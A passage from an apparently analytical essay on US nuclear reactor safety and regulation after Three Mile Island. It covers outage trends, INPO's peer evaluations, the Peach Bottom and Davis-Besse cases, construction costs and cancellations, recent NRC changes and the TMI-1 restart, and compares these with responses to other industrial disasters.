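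Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk of an unplanned outage was 20 percent lower in 1980–1985 and 49 percent lower in 1986–1991. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 44 to 54 percent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none.

The study's raw data also show that outages from operator error declined more than those from equipment failure. In the first period, operator error shut down one of these plants about once in every 264 days of running. In the last period it did so about once in every 1,110 days, a fall of 76 percent. Outages from equipment failure fell by about 61 percent. One would expect this pattern if better training caused some of the improvement. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and the number of training staff rose eightfold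 in a decade. The results also count against Charles Perrow's claim that complexity sets a firm limit on what management can achieve, because outages fell even though these plants kept their complicated designs. But Perrow was mainly concerned with rare, severe accidents, and the study measured ordinary ones.

David and colleagues think plants probably did not have fewer scrams because operators tolerated more trouble before shutting down, since instruments trigger most scrams automatically and the NRC was watching the settings closely. They concede a more serious problem with their measure. Before the accident, TMI-1 had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants despite having the same valve flaw as TMI-2, so an inspector who relied on this statistic in 1978 would have thought the site unusually safe.

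### Who or what deserves the credit

The reforms reached every plant at about the same time, so there are no unreformed American reactors to compare with the rest. Owners and operators were also gaining experience. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) notes that reactors have become more reliable around the world since the 1970s, including in countries without the NRC or INPO.

David and colleagues give two reasons to think the reforms mattered, the first of which is timing. Operators usually learn fastest when a plant is new, but most of the decline in risk came after 1985, when many of these plants were in their second decade. By then owners had finished rebuilding control rooms and retraining crews. This is a good argument that experience doesn't explain the whole decline, though other pressures were growing in the same years. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory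 Regime*, point out that after the accident state commissions also became more willing to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers, so a badly run plant cost its owner more.

Their other argument is that risk fell most at the worst plants, where the NRC and INPO would have concentrated their effort. Twelve of the 15 riskiest plants improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 safest. But much of this contrast comes from measuring the decline in absolute terms. The study's own estimates imply an average fall of a little under 60 percent among the riskiest 15 and about 40 percent among the safest. Some of the remaining difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study rejects this explanation because the best plants did not get worse, but a general improvement could have hidden any worsening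 at those plants.

Closing a poorly performing plant also improves the average without making the remaining plants safer. Sacramento's voters, for example, shut the troubled Rancho Seco plant in 1989. Closures probably had little effect on the recent figures, though. When the Nuclear Energy Institute recalculated the NRC's indicators from 2000 onward without the plants that later closed, it found almost the same averages.

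Owners also had more money at stake, and researchers do have a comparison group for this change. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned the market price for electricity instead of a regulated rate. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold plants with changes over the same period at the plants that utilities kept. The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower worker doses, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Other research found that the sales raised the plants' output by 10 percentage points. Hausman suggests that owners paid the market price maintain their plants better because they lose a great deal when a plant is shut. She also warns that the safety estimates are noisy, because events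 such as fires are rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. The sales probably did not make plants more dangerous, but there is only weak evidence that they made them safer.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licenses took 1 percent longer to review later reported about 0.4 percent fewer safety events. At that rate, a review twice as long would be associated with about 24 percent fewer events. The correlation holds after many statistical controls, but longer reviews may not have caused the difference. Plants with longer reviews may have differed in other ways, and some of the delay came from state governments that intervened for political reasons.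 Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that all the extra review time was wasted.

### How INPO works

Utilities created INPO within nine months of the accident, and by the end of 1980 every company operating or building a nuclear plant in the United States had joined. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million. The Kemeny Commission had complained that companies equated compliance with safety, and INPO tried to hold its members to a higher standard than the NRC required.

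Every year or two, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes "peer evaluators," experienced staff on loan from other companies, who watch control room crews and maintenance workers and compare their work with good practice elsewhere. The evaluators take what they learn back to their own plants. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, who has to respond with a plan.

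INPO also gives each plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives see one another's at a closed annual meeting. This is a shrewd way to embarrass executives whose plants have done badly, because their peers can judge a plant better than most shareholders or customers could.

Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires INPO membership and considers the evaluations when setting premiums. But premiums alone may be a weak incentive. A separate liability insurer, which used its own ratings, could cut its average premium of about $800,000 by 20 percent or raise it by 30 percent. The difference between the lowest and highest premiums was $400,000 a year, about the cost of one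 day's replacement power for the idle TMI-1.

INPO's other main jobs are to circulate reports of malfunctions, which the manufacturer and the NRC had failed to do before the accident, and to accredit training. An accrediting board that includes members from outside the industry reviews each plant's courses every few years and can put a program on probation.

The main study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed. The title refers to the belief that an accident at any plant could close all of them, which gave each company a reason to care how the others behaved. Rees thought this shared fear allowed the industry to regulate itself much better than most industries do. Interviews can show how such pressure works, but they cannot measure how many accidents it prevented, and people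 inside a successful program have reasons to praise it.

Outage statistics support INPO's focus on management. David and colleagues found no significant difference in outage risk within ten of eleven sets of reactors that shared a site and an owner. Similar reactors with different owners often had widely different outage risks.

### Peach Bottom

Rees's most revealing case is Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran downstream from Three Mile Island on the Susquehanna River. Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology* records that INPO, evaluating the plant in December 1984, found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. INPO pressed the company's executives to act, but they made few real changes. The NRC also had warning in 1985, when one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls.

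On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators regularly slept or played games on duty. The company had received INPO's private warning 27 months earlier. Peer pressure had failed because the executives did not think their reputation among other utilities was worth the trouble of changing the plant.

INPO became much more effective once the reactors were shut. The company drew up a recovery plan that largely blamed the control room staff. In early 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's leaders that the plan was inadequate because the fault lay with corporate management. The company's president and chairman both left that year, and the first reactor restarted in 1989 under new leadership. The NRC could keep the plant closed but would have found it awkward to tell a private company to replace its top executives. Other utilities could do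 that through INPO, and they were angry about the damage to the industry's reputation.

INPO's poor opinion of Peach Bottom seems to have been correct. David and colleagues estimated that both of the plant's reactors had almost twice the average risk of an unplanned outage in 1986–1991.

### Objections to INPO

The most common complaint is secrecy. People who live near a plant bear part of the risk but cannot find out the plant's grade. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for INPO reports that the agency held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. INPO's defenders reply that workers speak more openly about mistakes when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is a good reason to protect what an individual tells an evaluator, but a weaker one for hiding a plant's years of bad grades. Philadelphia Electric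 would have found its 1984 evaluation harder to ignore if the public had seen it.

A second objection is that INPO depends on the NRC, since it cannot fine a company or close a plant and its members fund it. People in the industry liked to call the NRC "the gorilla in the closet." Rees accepts the objection but replies that the two bodies do different jobs. INPO can ask for more than the law requires, and companies listen partly because they would rather deal with INPO than with the NRC. Peach Bottom fits this account well. Hausman similarly concludes that market incentives work only if a strong regulator can shut an unsafe plant.

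The quality of the NRC's own work therefore matters, and critics doubted it. In the 1990s the Project On Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the agency had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that owners said they had made. Another 76 had not been made. One problem had come back four times. Debris could clog the sump, a pit under the reactor from which pumps would recirculate spilled cooling water after a leak.

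### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a crew had wrongly cut the emergency cooling in 1977, were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor. They found a hole about the size of a football in the steel head of the pressure vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the chain reaction, had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, had been holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

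If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the top of the reactor. The emergency pumps should have replaced it, but investigators later found that the plant's sump might have clogged. The NRC eventually estimated that the fault had raised the chance of core damage to about 6 in 1,000, roughly 6,000 times the agency's threshold for a precursor. That made it one of the most dangerous events at an American reactor since 1979.

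There had been plenty of signs. Rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every few days, and boric acid coated the air coolers. The staff blamed leaks from other joints, which had occurred before, and believed that boric acid would do little harm on a hot surface because it dries out there. The openings for inspecting the head were small, and the owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly put off enlarging them. Each explanation was plausible by itself, much as each exemption for the two valves at TMI-2 had been.

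The NRC had a specific warning as well. After inspectors found cracked nozzles at Oconee, a South Carolina plant with similar reactors, the agency asked owners in August 2001 to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise shutdown date of February 16, 2002, partly because of a risk calculation. The calculation included cracks in the nozzles but not a hole in the reactor vessel head.

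The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The report also criticized the agency for in effect demanding proof of danger before acting. The presumption in favor of safety that the Kemeny Commission had recommended would have favored an early shutdown. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about how thoroughly it had inspected the head, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case.

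INPO's evaluators had visited Davis-Besse throughout these years and did not stop the corrosion either. One reason is probably that the reactor head sits inside the containment building, where people seldom go while a reactor is running, so a visiting team mostly sees crews at work and the plant's own records. The plant also had a good reputation, ran reliably and showed no problems in the NRC's rating system, so neither INPO nor the NRC had much reason to look harder. The industry's usual statistics did not reveal the leak, since a slow leak causes no scrams. Even after the discovery, the NRC reported no statistically significant adverse trend in industry safety through fiscal 2003. That was true of the averages, but an average over about a hundred reactors can easily hide one that is close to disaster.

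The Davis-Besse case shows a limit of the reforms more than it refutes the evidence that safety improved. The NRC and INPO had become good at reducing frequent, visible failures, but were much less reliable at finding a rare fault in a plant that had been running smoothly. Sullivan (2011), in *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, notes that after the Fukushima accident critics cited Davis-Besse as evidence that the NRC was too close to its industry. The response in 2002 was at least faster than the response to the 1977 warning. INPO told its members to examine how their own managers weighed production against safety, and in February 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor heads at all similar plants. Many owners replaced the heads.

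## What the accident and the reforms cost the nuclear industry

The reforms that probably made reactors safer also made them more expensive to build. Some supporters of nuclear power argue that the accident and the rules that followed ended reactor construction in the United States. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, argues that costs "went through the roof" for plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result.

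The accident made plants under construction more expensive, though researchers disagree about how much. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before March 1979, so the accident is a poor explanation for the end of new orders.

### Plants caught midway

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the broadest study of construction costs in 2016. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those built worldwide, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper. The study compared overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built overnight.

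Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that U.S. reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Since overnight cost excludes interest, Pielke attributes the higher cost to rework and redesign, and blames the NRC for changing its requirements during construction.

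Suppose a utility budgeted $1.5 billion and six years for a reactor, in line with plants finished before the accident, and had spent half the money by March 1979. If the final cost were 2.8 times the budget, or $4.2 billion, the utility would still have to pay $3.45 billion to finish the reactor. That is 4.6 times the remaining $750 million it had expected to pay. Many owners would sensibly abandon the project, even after spending $750 million on it.

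Interest widens the gap. If a builder spends evenly over *T* years and pays interest at rate *r*, the total cost is the overnight cost (the cost without interest) multiplied by (e^(*rT*) − 1) ÷ (*rT*).

| | Finished before the accident | Half-built at the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 6 years | 13.2 years |
| Overnight cost | $1.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Cost with 5% interest | $1.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
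| Cost with 10% interest | $2.1 billion | $8.7 billion |

This was the main complaint of Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, arguing that comparing reactor costs without interest and construction time has no economic basis. In the example, the half-built plant costs 3.4 times as much as the earlier one at 5 percent interest and 4.2 times as much at 10 percent, so overnight costs do understate the problem. But interest rates rose in those years for reasons unrelated to the accident, so including interest gives a better estimate of what owners paid but a worse estimate of the accident's effect.

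Koomey and colleagues also objected that the French figures left out €10 billion of costs, that only South Korea showed falling costs in the modern era, and that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. These are good reasons to doubt Lovering's broader conclusion that reactor costs have no inherent tendency to rise, but they do little to weaken the American result. Koomey and colleagues themselves accept that the accident raised costs through stricter requirements and longer construction. They also complained that Lovering had not released the data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download.

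A more serious problem is that costs were already rising quickly before the accident. An article from the Cato Institute divides the American reactors begun between 1967 and 1978 into two groups. Among the 48 finished before the accident, costs rose by 190 percent over the period, nearly tripling. The 51 finished afterward were generally started later, so they would have cost more even without the accident.

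Some rough assumptions show how much this matters. If the 190 percent increase took five years, costs were rising by about 24 percent a year. If the later group started three years after the earlier one on average, that trend alone would have made its reactors 1.9 times as expensive as the earlier ones. The accident and everything else that changed after 1979 would then account for a further factor of about 1.5, or about 2 if the trend had slowed to 12 percent a year. Either factor would be a heavy burden, though well below 2.8.

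Regulation probably caused some of the earlier increase too. Pielke cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 government guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. In 1971 a court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the AEC to revise its rules, which affected 88 reactors being licensed or built. One can therefore blame regulation for much of the cost of nuclear power without giving the accident a large role.

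### What the extra money paid for

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four standard designs they checked, the first plant was the cheapest, although builders normally expect a design to get cheaper with repetition.

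The study then used federal cost estimates for a common Westinghouse design, divided into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The rest came from equipment, materials and the labor to install them. The government's 1988 explanation included new safety rules, redesign and rework to meet them, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale among workers. Most of these involve regulation in some way, but the study could not determine how much each one added to the cost of the whole plant.

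The best evidence that the accident raised construction costs is that the amount of steel and concrete nuclear workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. Over the longer period it fell five to six times faster than in construction generally. The timing fits, because the NRC was demanding more paperwork and sending resident inspectors to building sites in those years. But interviews with workers suggest that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. They lacked tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas, and had to wait for other crews. New rules can cause crowding and rework, but they do little to explain the missing tools.

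Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimate that direct interference for safety, such as inspections that slowed the work, caused about 30 percent of the increase in the cost of containment buildings from 1976 to 2017. That figure should not be applied to whole plants or to the accident, because the containment costs they analyzed were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total construction cost in 1976 and 1987, and four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, as Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

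A few plants avoided the worst delays and cost increases. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, although it was under construction at the time of the accident. This was possibly because it was still at an early stage. Koomey and Nathan Hultman suggest in their essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the new rules did most harm to plants begun in 1973 and 1974. By 1979, these plants were too far along to change as easily as newer projects.

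### Orders and cancellations before the accident

By the time of the accident, utilities had been losing interest in new reactors for several years. According to Koomey and Hultman, they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, the same year Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published a history of the industry subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*.

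The main reason was that utilities had expected to sell much more electricity. Demand grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3 percent after the oil shocks. Over the ten years a plant could take to build, demand would almost double at the higher rate but grow by only about a third at the lower one. A utility that planned for 7 percent growth would have prepared for 46 percent more demand than it got.

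Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. That margin reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984, so the country had more power plants than it could use. Interest rates peaked at about 20 percent around 1980, which hurt reactors more than plants that were cheaper and quicker to build. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner at the time of the accident, later argued that competition shifted the risk of cost overruns from a utility's customers to investors.

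In *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The share is lower in the NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, which lists 93 reactors that utilities canceled under the old two-step licensing system, 28 of them (30 percent) before 1979. The NRC leaves out orders that utilities dropped before filing an application, which probably explains most of the difference.

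| Year of cancellation | Reactors | Already had a construction permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | 28 | 5 |
| 1979 | 4 | 0 |
| 1980–1984 | 52 | 27 |
| 1985–1995 | 9 | 8 |

The list gives some support to both sides. Cancellations were common before the accident, but they rose from an average of 5.6 a year in 1974–1978 to 10.4 a year in 1980–1984. They also became more expensive. Before the accident, utilities mostly canceled proposals, but 35 of the 61 reactors they canceled from 1980 on already had construction permits, and construction on some was well advanced.

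It is hard to know how many of the later cancellations the accident caused. One was clearly Forked River 1 in New Jersey, which belonged to a sister company of the utility that ran Three Mile Island. After the accident, the group could no longer afford it. But between 1982 and 1984, the Tennessee Valley Authority canceled eight reactors that had permits, after demand fell far short of its forecasts. Slow growth and high interest rates would have ended many of the canceled projects even without the accident, and a large increase in the cost of finishing them made canceling them easier.

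France and South Korea went on building reactors, which Pielke takes as evidence that policy rather than technology made American plants so expensive. France typically finished its early standard reactors in 65 to 90 months, while many American plants took 150 to 200. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because both countries had one state-owned utility building similar designs repeatedly, while American utilities bought many different designs from four manufacturers. Koomey and Hultman also point out that costs rose in France, Germany and Britain without any comparable accident.

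The accident most likely led to the cancellation of some projects that were already in trouble and made many of the remaining projects much more expensive. The boom in orders had already ended by 1979. It is harder to say whether orders would have recovered in the 1990s without the accident. Rules written after 1979 might have discouraged new orders, but cheap natural gas and competition from independent producers would have too.

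The long halt also added costs. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that lists among the causes a workforce with no recent experience of building reactors, along with unfinished engineering and faulty components. The industry's trouble had started early, however. Vogtle's owner first planned a Vogtle 3 and 4 in the 1970s and canceled them in 1974, five years before the accident.

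### Costs to people elsewhere

People outside the industry also paid. Devanney complains that the customers of the utility at Three Mile Island, who had nothing to do with the mistakes, bore most of the cost of the accident through higher electricity prices. Reactor shutdowns may also have harmed other people's health, because another power plant usually has to generate more electricity when a reactor stops.

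The economist Edson Severnini studied one such case in a 2017 paper in Nature Energy. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut all five of its working reactors, three at Browns Ferry in Alabama and two at Sequoyah in Tennessee, while the NRC was pressing it over safety. Severnini found that coal plants in the same system replaced most of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose in those plants' counties, and babies born there after the shutdown weighed less on average. The effect was larger where coal plants had increased their output more. This makes coincidence less likely, because there is no obvious reason for a general decline in infant health to follow the output of particular coal plants.

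The study is good evidence that shutting a reactor for safety can harm people who live far from it. The NRC did not usually include that kind of harm in its calculations. When it ranked the items in the TMI Action Plan, for example, it counted radiation exposure and cost but not coal smoke. A regulator considering whether to close a plant should at least ask what will replace its power.

Severnini's study does not show that the reforms as a whole harmed public health. It measured the effect of closing five reactors in a region with plenty of coal, and the result would be different where a utility could replace the power with hydroelectricity or cut demand. The Authority's reactors also had real problems. It closed Sequoyah because it could not show that electrical equipment would survive the heat and steam of an accident, an issue that critics had raised with the NRC before 1979. The study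 cannot show whether, without the reforms, the reactors would have kept running safely, closed anyway, or had an accident.

The reforms may also have reduced pollution over a longer period. The median American reactor produced 45 percent more electricity from the same capacity in 2000 than in 1980. If better training and maintenance caused even part of that increase, they kept a great deal of coal from being burned.

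Poberejsky and Gex (2024) put the harm much higher, estimating in a working paper that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from an old goal of 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000 and treat the accident as the reason the country missed it. But in 1979 the United States had only 164 reactors operating or with construction permits, and utilities were already canceling orders. Coal pollution certainly killed many people, but most of the missing reactors would not have been built even without the accident.

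### The NRC overhaul since 2024

Congress and President Trump have recently tried to make reactor licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, required the NRC to improve its rules for advanced reactors and to review applications efficiently and predictably, and it helped the agency recruit staff. The following year the NRC changed its mission statement, which still begins with protecting public health and safety but now has the agency do this by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The new wording is a step toward the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator, though it doesn't restore that role.

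Trump went much further in an executive order of May 23, 2025. He complained that the government had approved 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while only two of those approved since had entered commercial operation. This is a weak argument against the NRC, because utilities applied to build almost nothing for about thirty years after 1978, so the agency had little to approve. When utilities began applying again, the owners of six reactors at Levy in Florida, South Texas and V.C. Summer in South Carolina obtained combined licenses and then canceled the projects themselves.

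The order told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish a general rewrite of its rules by November 2026. It called for staff cuts, although licensing teams could grow, and told the agency to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. It also reasonably asked the NRC to reconsider the contested assumption that risk is proportional to radiation dose. Shrinking the advisory committee is harder to defend, since its members had asked for further study of possible accidents at TMI-2 two years before the plant got its license.

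In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman. The Kemeny Commission's proposal for a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at any time looks more dangerous when a president's main complaint is that the regulator is too cautious.

The NRC has since approved reactors more quickly. It approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor after a 14-month review, according to an NRC announcement (2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority will build it at Clinch River in Tennessee, where an earlier reactor project was cancelled in 1983. According to another NRC announcement (2026), a permit for a gas-cooled design was the third for an advanced reactor that year.

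Critics say the agency has become a rubber stamp, which the agency denies. Speed alone doesn't prove the critics right. Reviewers may work faster because applicants are better prepared or because managers have cut pointless steps, and a plant with a construction permit still needs an operating license. At older reactors, longer reviews correlate with slightly fewer safety events. That is a reason for some concern, but the correlation is too weak to show that 14 months is too short. Better evidence would be how often NRC reviewers still make applicants change a design, and whether their managers support them when this threatens a deadline.

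### The restart of TMI-1

Three Mile Island's TMI-1 reactor ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons with almost 15 years left on its license. Physics Today lists low natural gas prices and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for retiring American reactors in those years. Similar problems stopped reactor orders in the 1970s.

The growth of AI has changed the economics. In 2024 Constellation Energy, the plant's owner, announced that it would reopen the reactor, renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, and sell its power to Microsoft for 20 years to supply data centers. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation expects to return the 835-megawatt reactor to service in 2027, with help from a $1 billion federal loan. In June, federal energy regulators let the company transfer 760 megawatts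 of grid connection rights from another plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

Three Mile Island is one of three closed plants that American companies are trying to revive. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) notes that no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after starting decommissioning. Palisades in Michigan is the furthest along, but its owner had to pause fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the owners could restore these plants if they set a high enough safety standard and paid for it, but says they are not doing so. One of his concerns is that engineers designed the plants for the natural disasters of a time before climate change made extreme weather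 worse.

According to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*, Constellation must get approval to restore TMI-1's operating license conditions, return the reactor's equipment to a safe state, and make any upgrades those conditions require. The company inspected the steam generator tubes in 2024 and reported that the wear was within safety limits.

In July 2026 the NRC allowed Constellation to store new fuel at the site while the agency considered the restart. Eric Epstein, the director of Three Mile Island Alert, took this as a sign that the agency had already decided. *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (Combs, 2026) quotes him asking, "Who pays and stores fuel thinking the licence may not be approved?" The NRC replied that it was still considering the request.

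Storing fuel is weak evidence of a secret decision, since a company can choose to risk its own money. But Epstein's complaint resembles the Kemeny Commission's worry that officials would hesitate to demand expensive changes once an owner had spent heavily on a plant. This time the federal government also has money at stake. The loan office took part in the environmental review, which covered both the loan and the restart and found no significant impact. In late September 2026 Constellation was still seeking an exemption and three license amendments from the NRC, and it already hoped to run the reactor until 2054.

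## How other licensing systems changed after a disaster

Some parts of the response to Three Mile Island may have been peculiar to American reactors in the 1970s. The responses to four other disasters in licensed industries help show which parts were typical. Those disasters are the meltdowns at Fukushima, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide.

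### Japan after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the four main investigations, by the parliament, the government, a private group and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company. The company stressed that the wave was larger than anyone had planned for, while the parliament's commission called the accident man-made. According to Scientific American, the commission found that regulators knew the plant needed reinforcement to meet new guidelines but left the company to decide what to do.

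Japan's old regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Congress had ended a similar arrangement in the United States when it broke up the AEC in 1974. In January 2012 Japan's cabinet proposed a new regulator under the environment ministry, but withdrew the bill after parliament debated it. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, members of parliament then introduced their own bill for a more independent body. Parliament passed it in June, about two weeks before its own commission reported, and the Authority opened that September.

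*Japan gets a new nuclear safety body, now needs to write rules* reports that the 460 employees of the Authority's secretariat came from organizations such as the two safety bodies the Authority replaced. The Kemeny Commission distrusted reforms carried out by unchanged organizations and would have expected little from these staff. But the law also gave the Authority the power to apply new standards to existing plants, without the cost test in the American backfit rule. In November 2024 the Authority rejected a restart application for the first time, because an active fault might run under the reactor, Tsuruga 2. However, in 2022 secretariat staff met privately with economy ministry officials to discuss running old reactors for longer, before the Authority's commissioners had taken up the question, which is some evidence in favor of the Commission's distrust.

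After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors shut down one by one without any general order. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and the owners could not get political approval to restart them. The last one stopped in May 2012. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda let two reactors at Ohi restart that July because he feared power shortages, although the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, did not yet exist. After it was set up, its chairman said that no other reactor would restart until it had written its own safety rules (Yurman, 2012, *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*). The Ohi reactors shut again in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident had restarted.

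In 2023 the government put the cost of compensation, cleanup and decommissioning at about ¥23 trillion, or roughly $160 billion, not counting the fuel imported to replace nuclear power. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Their estimate depends on a statistical model, but like the Tennessee Valley study, it suggests that a long shutdown can itself do serious harm.

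### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, enforced safety rules but also sold drilling leases and collected the government's royalties. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided one month after the explosion to split the agency, citing its conflicting missions.

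That same week, President Obama created a commission to investigate the accident, so Salazar had chosen a remedy before the commission began work. In January 2011, the commission reported that the root cause was "failure of industry management," according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). It also criticized the regulator and wanted the safety officials to be independent of those who sold leases.

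It is doubtful how much the split could achieve. Many of the royalty collectors worked near Denver, far from the Gulf office that approved wells, so the two groups were already largely separate. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a book by Christopher Carrigan examines the agency closely and concludes that employees' confusion about their goals is not the main reason regulators with several jobs perform badly. A blog post, *Why Agencies Fail*, argues that the agency approved wells quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. If so, its successors would face much the same pressure.

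In late May 2010 the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work at 33 rigs but let existing wells keep producing. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order. He ruled that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger. The 1979 petition to suspend the license of every pressurized water reactor similarly lacked an explanation of why an accident at one reactor made the others an immediate danger.

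Salazar issued a new order in July, with a fuller justification, and lifted it in October, seven weeks early. But the department did not approve another well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011, nine months after the first order. Companies could challenge a formal ban in court fairly easily but had more trouble challenging slow decisions on applications. Feldman did eventually order the department to decide several applications.

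The commission recommended that the industry create a body like INPO to inspect its members, and warned against placing it within the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. The industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety there anyway. The accident cost BP more than $65 billion, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), the historian Edward Balleisen asked whether the changes were limited or cosmetic. They seem limited rather than cosmetic, because in 2010 the regulator required companies to adopt formal safety management systems, which the industry had resisted before the spill.

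### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a bad reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognize and correct such a fault within about four seconds. The exemption for the valves at TMI-2 depended on a similar assumption, that the crew would notice a leak in time to stop it.

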